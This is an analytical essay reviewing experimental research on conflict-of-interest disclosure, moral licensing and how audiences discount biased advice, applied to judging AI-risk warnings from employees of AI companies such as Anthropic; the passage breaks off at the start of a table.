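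### Two explanations for the worse advice

Strategic exaggeration means giving more biased advice because one expects the audience to discount it. Suppose an adviser thinks a house is worth $200,000 but wants the buyer to believe it is worth $230,000. If the buyer will take the figure at face value, the adviser says $230,000. If the adviser expects a disclosure to make the buyer subtract $20,000, they say $250,000. The adviser is no less honest in the second case, because they want to mislead the buyer by $30,000 in both.

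Loewenstein and colleagues point out a difficulty with this explanation. An adviser with no scruples should already have exaggerated as far as was profitable before any disclosure, so something must have been holding the advisers back. They may have feared that an absurd figure would put the estimator off, but disclosure makes estimators more suspicious, so that fear should lead advisers to tone their advice down. Or conscience may have held them back, since an adviser who feels comfortable misleading someone by $30,000 and no more would behave exactly like the one in the example.

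Cain and his co-authors use "moral licensing" to mean that advisers feel less guilty about misleading an audience once it has been warned. *Biased Advice* (Robertson 2010) describes the attitude as one in which the audience can "take it or leave it". The adviser who had stopped at $230,000 might now be willing to make the buyer believe the figure is $250,000, and might suggest $270,000 because the buyer will discount the advice.

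Strategic exaggeration and licensing both predict higher suggestions after a disclosure, so a higher suggestion can't show which explanation is right. An experimenter could test them by telling some advisers that the audience will never read the disclosure. Those advisers would have no discounting to offset, so strategic exaggeration should disappear. Licensing might well persist if advisers feel they have done their duty by disclosing. It would also help to ask advisers how much discounting they expect and how wrong they think it is to mislead someone who has been warned.

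The 2011 paper includes a study of each mechanism, which Loewenstein and colleagues summarise. In the first, many of the advisers who changed their advice after a disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased, apparently because they expected the audience to dismiss anything too blatant. Loewenstein and colleagues call this strategic restraint. So advisers who expect suspicion may give more biased or less biased advice, and the average effect depends on how many do each. The house-price results fit this, because the advisers' suggestions varied much more with disclosure than without.

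In the second study, participants thought it less unethical to give deliberately misleading advice if a disclosure came first. Loewenstein and colleagues consider this strong evidence of moral licensing. It is good evidence that people think disclosure partly excuses misleading advice, but someone can think that and still not mislead a client. A study of moral judgements therefore can't show how much of the extra exaggeration comes from licensing.

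In the coin-jar experiment, an adviser earned the maximum once the estimate was just over $5 too high. Without disclosure, advisers exaggerated by only $3.32, so many of them passed up money they could have tried for, which suggests that conscience or caution restrained them. With disclosure, they exaggerated by $7.10. Advisers who expected estimators to copy their figure had little reason to go that far, so some were presumably allowing for a discount. They may also have wanted a margin for error, as they weren't sure what the jars were worth. I suspect both mechanisms were at work, but the data can't show how much each contributed.

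### Repeating the experiment and changing the setting

Sunita Sah, who co-wrote *The Limits of Transparency*, published a replication of Cain and colleagues' house-price study in 2019. She kept the procedure for advisers the same and changed it slightly for the audience. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflict. She found little or no sign that disclosure led audiences to make higher estimates or larger errors, or to discount the advice more. But when she pooled her data with the original study's, audiences earned less with disclosure than without.

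That makes the effect on advisers fairly well established, at least for anonymous people advising on house prices for a reward. The evidence of harm to audiences is weaker. A pooled analysis of two studies depends heavily on the first, which had already found a loss. The audience results are also hard to reconcile, because if advice becomes more inflated and people don't discount it more, their estimates should rise. Perhaps estimators varied too much for experiments of this size to measure the change.

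Other experimenters found no extra bias after disclosure. In one study of financial advice, with 54 advisers and 65 clients, the conflict of interest hurt the clients, but disclosing it hurt the advisers, as supporters of disclosure would hope. The researchers saw neither moral licensing nor strategic exaggeration. With only 26 advisers in one group and 28 in the other, they could have missed a moderate effect. However, the coin-jar experiment had even fewer conflicted advisers per group, so its results call for the same caution.

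*Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts* reports an experiment, sponsored by the Dutch pension research network Netspar, that addressed the mechanisms more directly. The researchers measured how advisers expected their audience to react, so they could distinguish strategic responses to disclosure from moral ones. Deceptive advice and mistrust were as common with disclosure as without it. The advisers didn't expect disclosure to change the audience's reaction much, and they didn't find deception more acceptable when their interests were disclosed.

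This null result can be reconciled with Cain's findings. Advisers exaggerate strategically only if they expect people to discount their advice, and moral licensing occurs only if they think a warning excuses deception. The advisers in the Netspar study held neither belief and didn't change their advice. It is still unclear why they didn't see disclosure as an excuse when the participants in the 2011 study did.

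*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) may explain at least some of these differences. Disclosure increased bias in some experiments and reduced it in others, depending on what advisers took to be normal in their role. Sah's explanation is that disclosure draws advisers' attention to the conflict between their own interest and the client's, and so to whatever rule they think applies to it. This reminder makes their advice worse if the rule is that everyone looks after themselves, and better if it is that clients come first.

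When Sah asked ordinary research participants to play advisers, disclosure tended to increase bias in those playing financial advisers and reduce it in those playing medical advisers. Among professional advisers, it typically reduced bias in both fields. The amateurs seem to have acted on a stereotype that financial advisers are selfish, which working financial advisers didn't share, or at least didn't act on while being studied.

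The students who valued jars and houses belonged to no profession, had no code of conduct, and were given little besides a reward for high estimates to suggest how an adviser should behave. In the house-price study, the reward also rose faster the further the estimate overshot. Raising an estimate from $5,000 to $10,000 too high earned the adviser an extra 10 cents, while raising it from $45,000 to $50,000 too high earned an extra 90 cents. It isn't surprising if many of them treated the task as a game of pushing the number up. By contrast, the financial-advice experiment that found no extra bias drew on a statement of advisers' duties from Australian company law, similar to some banks' promise to put clients first. If the advisers took that statement seriously, Sah's theory would predict roughly this result.

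Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, studied working doctors' tendency to favour treatments from their own specialty, as when a surgeon recommends surgery. Doctors who disclosed this bias recommended their specialty's treatment more strongly, as did doctors who raised the possibility of seeing someone from another specialty. They may have felt that they had been fair to the patient and could now push harder. Or doctors with the strongest opinions may also be the most likely to mention them, in which case disclosure did not cause the stronger recommendations.

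Unlike an adviser with a secret commission, these doctors probably believed what they recommended. A reminder that patients come first would not restrain a surgeon who is convinced that surgery is best for the patient. The same may be true of an AI researcher whose conflict is mainly a long-held conviction.

Cain and Banker argue that the experiments favourable to disclosure often don't carry over to real life. They say disclosure works best when the laboratory makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas bias in a field such as medicine is often unintentional. This is a good point, but it applies to the unfavourable experiments too. The advisers who inflated their house price estimates were also misleading people on purpose. They also couldn't turn down the conflict of interest, as real advisers sometimes can.

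### How solid is moral licensing?

Psychologists had described a similar effect, which they called self-licensing, before Cain and his co-authors wrote about moral licensing in disclosure. *Moral Licensing*, by Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, describes the original demonstration from 2001, in which people who had picked a Black applicant for one job were afterwards more likely to recommend a White applicant for another. The idea is that after a good deed, people feel they have earned the right to behave worse. Researchers have also reported the effect in cheating, charitable donations, environmental behaviour and luxury purchases.

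The largest recent review of this work, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), is a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. It measures the effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). When other people could see what participants did, g was 0.65, which means about 74 percent of people who hadn't first done a good deed would behave better than the average person who had. When nobody was watching, g was 0.13 and the figure would be about 55 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if there were no effect.

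Publication bias accounted for part of this small effect. The average effect was 0.26 in published experiments and 0.02 in unpublished ones. After a correction for this bias, g was 0.51 for people under observation and about zero for the rest. The researchers conclude that licensing is mostly about reputation. Someone who has shown others that they are decent can be slightly less decent for a while without losing their good name.

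The figure of 0.51 is based on only 11 results from 546 people, and plausible values range from zero to 0.79. The experiments being compared also differed in many ways besides whether people were observed. A large experiment that randomly assigned people to act in public or in private would be more convincing.

Donnelly and colleagues instead repeated the experiments. They started from 224 articles connected with the topic, picked studies at random from those they could run online, and used samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. Most of the replicators were doctoral students in a seminar taught by Leif Nelson and Don Moore, who had proposed moral licensing as an effect of disclosure. Licensing appeared in 73 percent of the original findings but only 8 percent of the replicated ones (two of 25), and one of those two was only marginally significant. In another 20 percent, people who had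 done something good went on to behave better, which is the opposite of licensing. The remaining 72 percent showed no effect.

These results are good reason to doubt a typical published claim of licensing. But all the replications took place online, where participants usually have no one watching them. The meta-analysis also found almost no effect in online experiments (g = 0.07), compared with a larger one in person (g = 0.30). So the replications are good evidence that licensing is weak or absent in private, but they don't show whether it occurs in front of others.

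This literature may also not apply well to disclosure. In most licensing experiments, participants first do a good deed or recall one. Cain's advisers did nothing especially good, since the rules forced them to disclose. They may have changed their behaviour because they thought the audience could now look after itself, an excuse that doesn't depend on having earned moral credit. The advisers also worked in cubicles under code numbers, so any mechanism based on reputation should have had little effect. Yet disclosure made their advice worse, and did so again in Sah's replication. This suggests that the cause was the excuse or strategic exaggeration, and that the effect on advisers doesn't depend on whether moral licensing holds up in general.

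### Disclosing a conflict in public

A researcher who tells a television audience that they own shares in an AI company is being watched very closely. If they volunteered the information, they have also done something creditable, which Cain's advisers had not. The 2025 meta-analysis found licensing under these conditions, so the researcher might then feel freer to overstate a danger or dismiss one. But their later claims are recorded too. The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly involved small lapses with minor consequences for the person, while a researcher whom colleagues catch exaggerating in public may face consequences for years.

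According to Sah, how advisers respond to disclosing a conflict depends largely on which role the disclosure brings to mind. A researcher who states their employer at a scientific conference may remember that scientists owe their audience the truth, while a company's head of communications may be reminded that they work for the company. The wording might also matter, since an adviser who says "I own shares, so check what I say against other sources" may have a different attitude from one who recites a line required by the legal department.

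Advisers who expect to be disbelieved have a reason to exaggerate, even if they don't feel that disclosing a conflict entitles them to. An employee who thinks the public dismisses every warning from an AI company as marketing has a reason to choose more alarming words, and a colleague who thinks the public distrusts corporate reassurance has a reason to sound more confident than they are. Others may tone their claims down to seem credible. Listeners can't tell from a speaker's affiliation alone which of these the speaker has done.

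Disclosing the conflict after the researcher has spoken could reduce the problem. If a journalist adds the shareholding to an article after the interview, and the researcher didn't expect it, the audience learns about the conflict, but the researcher had no reason to adjust their claims for the disclosure and could not use it as an excuse. This would not work for long, because researchers would soon come to expect it.

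Disclosure may still help the listener even when it makes the speaker less reliable. In the worked example, the speaker who gains from warnings issued one 90 percent of the time if the danger was real and 60 percent of the time if it wasn't. Suppose disclosure raised these figures to 95 and 80 percent. The likelihood ratio of a warning would fall from 1.5 to about 1.2, so a warning should raise a 10 percent belief in the danger only to about 12 percent. A listener who knew about the conflict, but not how disclosure had changed the speaker's behavior, would go to 14 percent. Without disclosure, a listener who assumed the speaker was neutral would go to 31 percent, when the correct figure was 14. With these numbers, disclosure is well worth having and would do harm only if listeners largely failed to act on it.

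## What audiences do with a disclosure

An audience that learns about a speaker's conflict of interest is supposed to rely on the speaker less. In most experiments people say they trust the speaker less, but their behavior is harder to predict. Some have still followed the advice, and others have turned away from advisers who had served them well. Experts judging research have sometimes rated it lower because of who paid for it and sometimes ignored the funding.

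### Following advice one doesn't trust

*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people advised strangers on a choice between two lotteries. In the first, 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh took part in pairs, with one person advising and the other choosing. Each lottery offered the chooser a die roll for a set of small prizes, mostly gift cards and chocolate bars. Lottery A was plainly better, and 98 percent of people in a pilot study preferred it. But most advisers would get a roll of their own only if the chooser picked B. The adviser wrote a recommendation on a form listing all the prizes, handed it to the chooser, and watched them decide.

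When the form didn't mention the adviser's interest, 42 percent of choosers picked the worse lottery, B. When advisers had to write out that they gained only if the chooser picked B, 76 percent picked it. Slightly more of the disclosing advisers recommended B, but even among choosers whose adviser recommended it, the share who picked it rose from 53 to 81 percent. After a disclosure, these choosers trusted the advice less (2.9 on a five-point scale, down from 3.4), were less pleased with their choice, and felt more uncomfortable about turning the adviser down.

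Sah and her co-authors call this combination the burden of disclosure, and compare it to meeting a panhandler. The adviser means "I gain if you choose B" as a warning, but the chooser hears a request for a favour, which is awkward to refuse face to face. In the later experiments, it mattered a great deal who disclosed the conflict and whether the adviser was watching. Neither should have mattered much if choosers were simply being generous. The table gives the share of choosers who picked the worse lottery.

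| How the chooser decided | No disclosure | Adviser disclosed | Third party disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the adviser | 42% | 76% | |
| The same, with bigger prizes | 30% | 75% | |
| The same, with one prize that only the adviser knew | 55% | 82% | |
| In front of the adviser | | 75% | 53% |
| In front of the adviser | | 77% | 60% if the adviser knew about it, 43% if not |
| In front of the adviser, with a chance to revise in private | 21% | 71%, then 41% | |
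| In private | 12% | 42% | |

Privacy, a chance to reconsider and disclosure by a third party all weakened the pressure, but none of them clearly removed it. Even choosers who decided after the adviser had left were more than three times as likely to pick the worse lottery if the adviser had disclosed a conflict. They may still have felt some pressure, because the adviser would later learn their choice from whether a voucher arrived. It is unclear whether disclosure by a third party was better than no disclosure. The experiments that tested it had no group without disclosure, and in the other experiments the share of that group picking the worse lottery ranged from 12 to 55 percent, too wide a range to use as a baseline.

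A newspaper reader is unlikely to feel this burden, since an AI researcher gains almost nothing from one reader's belief and will never learn of it. A government official briefed in person by a company's staff is closer to the Pittsburgh choosers. Cain and Banker describe a related pressure that can affect even people with no wish to do anyone a favour. After a disclosure, rejecting the advice can look like an accusation, so people go along with it to avoid seeming distrustful. The official could ease both pressures by waiting a week and deciding away from the company's staff.

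### Punishing an honest adviser

Most of the advice in the lottery experiments was bad, so the choosers' distrust was justified. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments, with 1,766 people in total, on how people treat an adviser who has a conflict of interest but gives good advice.

In the first, 374 working adults chose between two lotteries presented as investment portfolios, one worth $17 on average and the other $13. The adviser always recommended the better one. Half of them also read that the adviser would receive a $10 bonus if they took this advice. Of those who read this disclosure, 33 percent wanted a different adviser for their next decision, compared with 14 percent of those who did not.

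As Sah and Feiler expected, being able to check the advice didn't help. Clients who could see every prize in both portfolios, and so could confirm that the adviser was right, reacted to a disclosure at least as strongly as clients who couldn't. Among these fully informed clients, 13 percent of those who read a disclosure took the worse portfolio, compared with 4 percent of those who didn't.

Sah and Feiler call the loss of trust a disclosure penalty. They think people question the adviser's character as well as the advice, and blame the conflict of interest on that character instead of the circumstances. In their second experiment, 164 students received good advice of the same kind, then chose between a guaranteed sum and whatever share of $10 the adviser had allotted them. On average, students who had read no disclosure were willing to rely on the adviser unless the guaranteed sum exceeded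 $3.69. For students who had read a disclosure, the threshold was $3.13.

Wanting a different adviser next time may be a reasonable precaution. An adviser's bonus can match the client's interest today and conflict with it tomorrow, and good advice given when they match is no evidence of how the adviser would behave when they conflict. Choosing the worse portfolio is harder to defend, because these clients could see all the prizes. They no longer depended on the adviser's word, so the bonus should have stopped mattering, just as a lobbyist's salary stops mattering once readers have checked the proof.

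One of the remaining experiments tested how people respond to testimony against interest. Sah and Feiler told 541 people about an adviser who would earn a bonus only if the client chose the worse of two portfolios. When the adviser recommended the worse portfolio, disclosure raised the share who wanted a new adviser from 32 to 56 percent. When the adviser recommended the better one and so gave up the bonus, the share was about the same with disclosure (20 percent) as without it (19 percent). Sah and Feiler suggest that two effects cancelled out, because clients held the conflict against the adviser but also admired the sacrifice (the "altruistic signal").

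If that is right, removing the blame should leave the admiration. In the next experiment, some clients also learned that the adviser had no say in which portfolio earned the bonus. Of these clients, 7 percent wanted a new adviser, compared with 18 percent after an ordinary disclosure and 14 percent after none. The difference between 7 and 14 percent could be due to chance, but these clients rated the adviser as significantly more trustworthy than clients who received no disclosure did (5.47 versus 4.97 on a seven-point scale). This fits the theory, although the clients who got the explanation also learned of the bonus before they saw the portfolios, which may have softened the effect of the news.

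The last experiment used a true story from an emergency room, in which a doctor advised against a neck scan that a father was demanding for his daughter. In one version, the doctor also mentioned that his hospital, "like most hospitals", was paid for each scan. People who read this version were more willing to listen to the doctor in future than those who read the story without the disclosure (5.54 against 4.97 out of seven). No version disclosed the payment without adding "like most hospitals", so the effect of that phrase is unknown.

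In the worked example, a warning deserved far more weight when the speaker stood to lose by giving it than when the speaker was neutral. The clients in Sah and Feiler's research gave a self-sacrificing adviser no such extra credit unless they had some reason not to blame the adviser for the conflict. The comparison is loose, because the clients were rating a person, not estimating a probability. But it suggests that AI researchers whose warnings could lower the value of their own shares may get less credit than they deserve, because some listeners will blame them for owning the shares. Researchers also have a harder time than emergency doctors saying that the conflict came with the profession, since plenty of AI researchers don't work for AI companies.

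### Taking disclosure as a sign of honesty or expertise

Admitting an awkward fact can make a speaker seem more honest. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, tested this with an email from an imaginary insurance agent about two identical car insurance policies. The agent recommended one of them, supposedly because that company had better customer service. In some versions the agent disclosed a higher commission on the recommended policy, and in some of these also said that the law required the disclosure.

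Readers discounted the recommendation when the agent disclosed the commission, and discounted it further when the agent added that the law required the disclosure. They also considered the agent less trustworthy in that case, which seems to explain at least part of the extra discounting. Apparently some readers had given the agent credit for candour after the plain disclosure, and withdrew it once they knew that the agent had no choice.

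Sah and Feiler found no such credit for candour. In one experiment, when the adviser's disclosure began "I would like you to know", 50 percent of clients wanted a new adviser, compared with 27 percent of those who read no disclosure. In another, where the advice was poor, trust fell about equally whether the disclosure seemed voluntary or compulsory. The insurance buyers may have cared more about candour because they couldn't check the agent's claims about customer service, whereas people choosing a lottery can look at the prizes. If so, candour should matter a lot to people hearing AI forecasts, which they can't check either.

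Audiences can also mistake a conflict of interest for a qualification. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain point out that a client who learns that an adviser has invested in a fund may conclude that the adviser knows the fund well. Sah and Feiler cite earlier research, including work on sponsored blog posts, in which disclosure made advisers seem more expert and persuasive to people who gave it little thought. People who did think about the disclosure trusted the adviser less.

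This is a particular problem for AI because naming a researcher's employer both discloses a conflict of interest and gives a credential. Television viewers who see the caption "researcher at Google DeepMind" learn who pays the speaker, and also that the speaker probably knows more about the newest models than they do. They are often right about the expertise, and should give the claim more weight because of it. But a viewer who is only half watching may notice the expertise and miss the conflict.

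### Doctors reading about drug trials

Scientists and doctors can judge a study's methods as well as its funding, so they might handle disclosures better. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues tested this on specialists in internal medicine in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (2012). According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), 269 of them assessed summaries of three trials of invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was, for example its size, its dropout rate and whether it was blinded. They also varied the funding statement, which named a drug company in some versions and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, in others.

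The doctors recognised the stronger trials and had more confidence in them. But when a drug company had paid for a trial, they thought it less rigorous, had less confidence in its results and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the NIH, NEJM Clinician reported. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors had downgraded industry-funded research about equally whether its quality was high or low. That worried him and his co-authors, who thought a trial's rigour should be the main reason to believe it, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard.

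Whether the doctors were too distrustful of industry-funded trials depends on where the bias in industry research comes from. In the Cochrane review it didn't seem to come from sloppy methods, and Oostrom traced most of it in her sample to unpublished trials, which a reader can't see. So the doctors had some reason to be wary of even the best industry-funded trials. But they were wrong to rate the methods as worse, because a trial with the same patients and blinding is equally rigorous whoever pays for it.

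It is also uncertain whether doctors discount like this in practice. The participants knew that the trials were fictional and that the study was about funding disclosures, so they would have had a good idea of which answer looked responsible. Researchers who hid their purpose found much less discounting.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave each of 354 French general practitioners a single summary, adapted from one of 75 real industry-funded trials. Some versions left out the funding, some named the company that paid, and some also listed the authors' ties to it. Compared with no disclosure, doctors' confidence in the conclusions was 0.2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 when the summary named the company, and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' ties. Both differences could easily be due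 to chance. The researchers had designed the study to detect only a large effect, and their data are consistent with a fall of as much as 1.3 points.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, ran a similar test on 395 Dutch psychiatrists with a fictional antipsychotic. Those who read that a drug company had funded the trial rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, and those who didn't rated it at 4.76, again a difference that could be chance. When asked afterwards whether a drug company can influence study results, the psychiatrists agreed at an average of 8.0 out of 10, but they hadn't applied that general belief to the trial they read about.

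The result did affect the psychiatrists. They found the trial less credible when the new drug did well (4.29) than when it was no better than the existing treatment (5.10). Discounting good results may be a rough but useful substitute for discounting by funder, since publication bias favors good news about new drugs. Psychiatrists who had recently received drug company money also rated the trial 1.27 points higher than their colleagues. That comparison rests on only 14 people, but it is a reminder that members of an audience can have interests of their own.

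### Peer reviewers

Peer reviewers have more time and better information than a doctor skimming a summary, because they read the full paper and their job is to find its faults. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. From 2014 to 2018, 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts without knowing who had written them. An automated system emailed the authors' conflict-of-interest statements to about half of the reviewers and withheld them from the rest. The main comparison used the 888 manuscripts that had reviewers from both groups.

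Reviewers who received the disclosure statements rated the papers 2.74 out of 5 for overall desirability, and those who didn't rated them 2.70. When the authors had declared a conflict, the scores were 2.96 with the statement and 2.85 without it, so disclosure had, if anything, helped the paper slightly. The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference ran from a loss of 0.05 points to a gain of 0.26. Editors at the journal had said that a difference of about 0.4 points would change their decision on a paper.

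This is much stronger evidence of no effect than the smaller studies of doctors, but it is weaker for commercial funding. The journal also counted grants from universities and governments as conflicts, and only 115 of the 525 manuscripts with a declared conflict had commercial funding. For those 115, the scores were 2.88 with disclosure and 2.85 without. With so few manuscripts, John and colleagues couldn't rule out a penalty of up to 0.24 points.

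In a later survey, 78 percent of the reviewers who responded remembered the information, so they hadn't simply missed the emails. They considered conflicts of interest important and strongly believed that they could correct for them, but nobody had told them how. Michael Callaham, the journal's editor-in-chief, who co-wrote the paper, said in Lab Manager's *Study* that even experienced reviewers usually can't describe a specific way to deal with a declared conflict. The profession hasn't agreed on whether they should recommend rejection, look harder at the methods or ask for another expert's opinion.

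Perhaps the reviewers didn't need the statements because they could see any bias in the manuscript itself. John and colleagues reply that reviewers who hadn't received the statements should then have scored papers with conflicts lower, but they scored them higher. But papers with outside funding may be better on average, which could hide a penalty for bias. A better reason to doubt the explanation is that some kinds of bias can't be seen in a manuscript, such as a sponsor's decision not to submit a different manuscript.

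Magnus Løberg, quoted in Tidsskriftet (2020), a Norwegian medical journal, wasn't surprised by the result. He suggested that people judge quality by whether the researchers did things correctly, and that a conflict of interest might instead affect a study's credibility. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't reconcile the studies. Kesselheim's doctors rated industry-funded trials as less rigorous and also had less confidence in them, while the French and Dutch doctors showed no clear change even in confidence or credibility. The difference is likelier to come from how much the funding stood out. Kesselheim's doctors compared several short summaries in a study they knew was about funding, whereas the reviewers had a whole manuscript to think about.

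### Is disclosure only good for catching liars?

Cain and Banker object that the design of the experiments favourable to disclosure made the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. In Koch and Schmidt's experiments, advisers knew that the true value lay in a narrow range, and many suggested figures outside it. Feedback then often exposed the lie to the audience before the next round, so the audience had proof of dishonesty as well as news of the conflict. Church and Kuang allowed investors to penalise bad advisers. If an investor chose to do so, the system punished any adviser who had lied, even if the investor hadn't noticed the lie.

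Advisers in Cain's experiments with jars and houses had a wide range of plausible values, or no range at all, so they could claim their advice was sincere. Their audiences couldn't tell an exaggeration from an honest mistake. Cain and Banker compare this to the difference between learning that your doctor lies to you and learning that your doctor might be biased. Patients usually learn only that their doctor might be biased, and Cain and Banker think disclosure does little to help them in that case.

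The article defends Cain's own experiments against rival studies, yet its closing statement declares no conflicts of interest. Readers can check the argument against the published designs, so Cain's stake in it isn't a reason to dismiss it. A more serious limitation is that the studies it criticises mostly measured whether advisers behaved better, and only indirectly measured how well audiences discounted the advice.

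People's reactions to a disclosure don't match how obvious the dishonesty is. The Pittsburgh choosers could see that the lottery was worse and took it anyway, while Sah and Feiler's clients turned against advisers whose honesty they could verify. Disclosure can therefore have strong effects in either direction even when no one detects dishonesty.

But an exposed lie shows an audience how large the bias was, which a disclosure doesn't. A client who learns that a house sold for $200,000 after the adviser suggested $250,000 knows roughly how much to subtract next time. Without such feedback, people know only that the advice may be biased, and the peer reviewers in that position made no correction that John and colleagues could detect. The evidence supports Cain and Banker if their claim is that disclosure alone rarely leads people to correct accurately for honest bias.

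Among AI risk claims, forecasts are the hardest to check, so a disclosure is least likely to help the audience correct them accurately.

### Discounting too little or too much

People are likely to discount a claim too little when something distracts them from the disclosure, such as a long manuscript or an impressive job title. They also find it hard to disregard a number once they have heard it. Cain and Banker mention research in which advice influenced people even after a clear warning that it was random. Like the estimators in the house-price experiment, a viewer who hears a shareholder say "10 percent" may discount the figure, but not by enough, and settle on 8.

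People are more likely to discount a claim too much when the conflict of interest is the most striking thing they know about the speaker. This mistake is easiest to recognise when they could have judged the claim on its merits. If an AI company publishes a safety test that outsiders can rerun, someone who rejects the result because of its source is making the same mistake as the clients who took the worse portfolio. Listeners also discount too much if they distrust a warning because the speaker owns shares that the warning would make less valuable.

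Even a careful listener can't work out the right discount from a disclosure, because the same wording can fit cases that call for different discounts. Suppose a researcher warns of a danger that the listener thinks is 10 percent likely, and adds that they own shares in an AI company. If the researcher gains from warnings, the listener should raise their estimate to 14 percent, using the figures given earlier. The new estimate should be 26 percent if the researcher gains but knows the technology unusually well, 12 percent if having to disclose the shares made them less scrupulous, and 53 percent if the warning is likely to cost them money.

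More detail would help somewhat. A listener who knew the size of the shareholding could judge how strong the temptation was, and one who knew when the researcher could sell might work out whether the temptation was to overstate or understate the risk. But people respond differently to the same temptation, and the audience may lack the background to interpret the details. *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a post on the blog The Incidental Economist, notes that patients who enrol in clinical trials may be unable to judge whether a researcher's financial ties are relevant to them.

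Drug research is unusual in that someone has measured its typical bias. Cochrane's estimate gives a doctor a starting point, though a particular trial may be much more or less biased than average. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no track record from which to make such an estimate.

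## Researchers employed by AI companies

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic. In September 2026 he wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10 percent. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned with a similar warning. Readers of the post can find out who employs Hubinger, but it is much harder to tell whether working at Anthropic made him more or less likely to write it.

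In the worked example, a warning should raise a listener's belief from 10 percent to 14 percent if the speaker gains from warnings, and to 53 percent if the speaker loses from them. A listener who can't decide which applies can average over the two. Even a fairly cynical listener, who thinks it 80 percent likely that the speaker gains, should end up slightly more worried, at about 16 percent. One who thinks it only 20 percent likely should end up at about 29 percent.

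### The case that warnings help the company

Critics who think AI companies advertise themselves by frightening people call the practice criti-hype. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who say their product could wipe out humanity are also saying their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Serazio (2026) makes the same charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, as does Marx (2026) in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. Marx also thinks such stories distract from the environmental damage AI companies do.

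Some analysts who follow these companies agree that the warnings do no commercial harm. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked analysts and investors about them in the week of Hubinger's post. An analyst at the ratings firm S&P said that he didn't care about an AI apocalypse and that the subject didn't come up much in meetings. Peck explains that the warnings might even help, because if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy more AI to defend themselves. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that a company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was, wants this much attention.

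Warnings might also lead to rules that favour the leading AI companies. In *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Ough (2026) sets out the argument that public worry produces regulation, the leading companies help to write it, and newcomers can't afford to comply. Elon Musk called the uproar over Coxon's post a "psy op", though he has his own interest as the owner of a competing AI company. Critics can also point to Anthropic's draft AI bill, which leaked in the autumn. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

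Acknowledging the risks of AI can also help a company recruit. Researchers who fear AI, some of whom are highly skilled, are unlikely to join a company that dismisses the danger. Anthropic looks for people who share its concerns, according to Axios' *Scoop*. One applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for the sake of safety and its stock went to zero.

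In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026, Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He says that journalists rarely ask where the insiders' claims come from, and that the men themselves now seem to believe the myth. If so, their bias is unintended, and showing that they are sincere would not answer his criticism.

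### The case that warnings hurt it

After Coxon's and Hubinger's posts, dozens of members of Congress called for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a ban would destroy much of what investors in AI companies are paying for. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some of his peers feared talk of doom would prompt the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute theirs. If an AI system does serious harm, the victims' lawyers will also want to quote a safety lead who said his employer had no plan for controlling what it was building.

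Other industries with deadly products have mostly denied the danger. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how tobacco firms accepted in private that smoking caused lung cancer but spent decades casting doubt on it in public. This suggests they didn't think frightening the public was good for business. Critics can fairly reply that being lethal doesn't make a cigarette better, whereas an AI that could overpower humanity would presumably also be very good at office work. That explains why a company would boast about its AI's power, but not why Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence.

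The fear is also older than the companies. Ball himself mentions *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. So the companies didn't invent the story to sell their products, although they may repeat it more often because it helps sell them.

The critics' evidence about investors consists of a few people's opinions. Anthropic's shares weren't yet trading, so nobody could see how the price reacted. Investors may also be calm because they don't believe the warnings, in which case the harm to the company would come from legislators who do believe them.

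How regulation affects an AI company depends on the rule. Paperwork that costs every developer $50 million would ruin a start-up but barely affect a large company. A limit on the most powerful models would restrain only the few companies that can build them. An employee whose warnings lead Congress to regulate can't choose which kind of rule it passes.

### Which claims suit an employer

Employees of AI companies make several kinds of risk claim, and each kind affects the employer differently. Much of the disagreement comes from treating them all as the same kind of "warning."

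| Claim | How it could help the company | How it could hurt the company |
|---|---|---|
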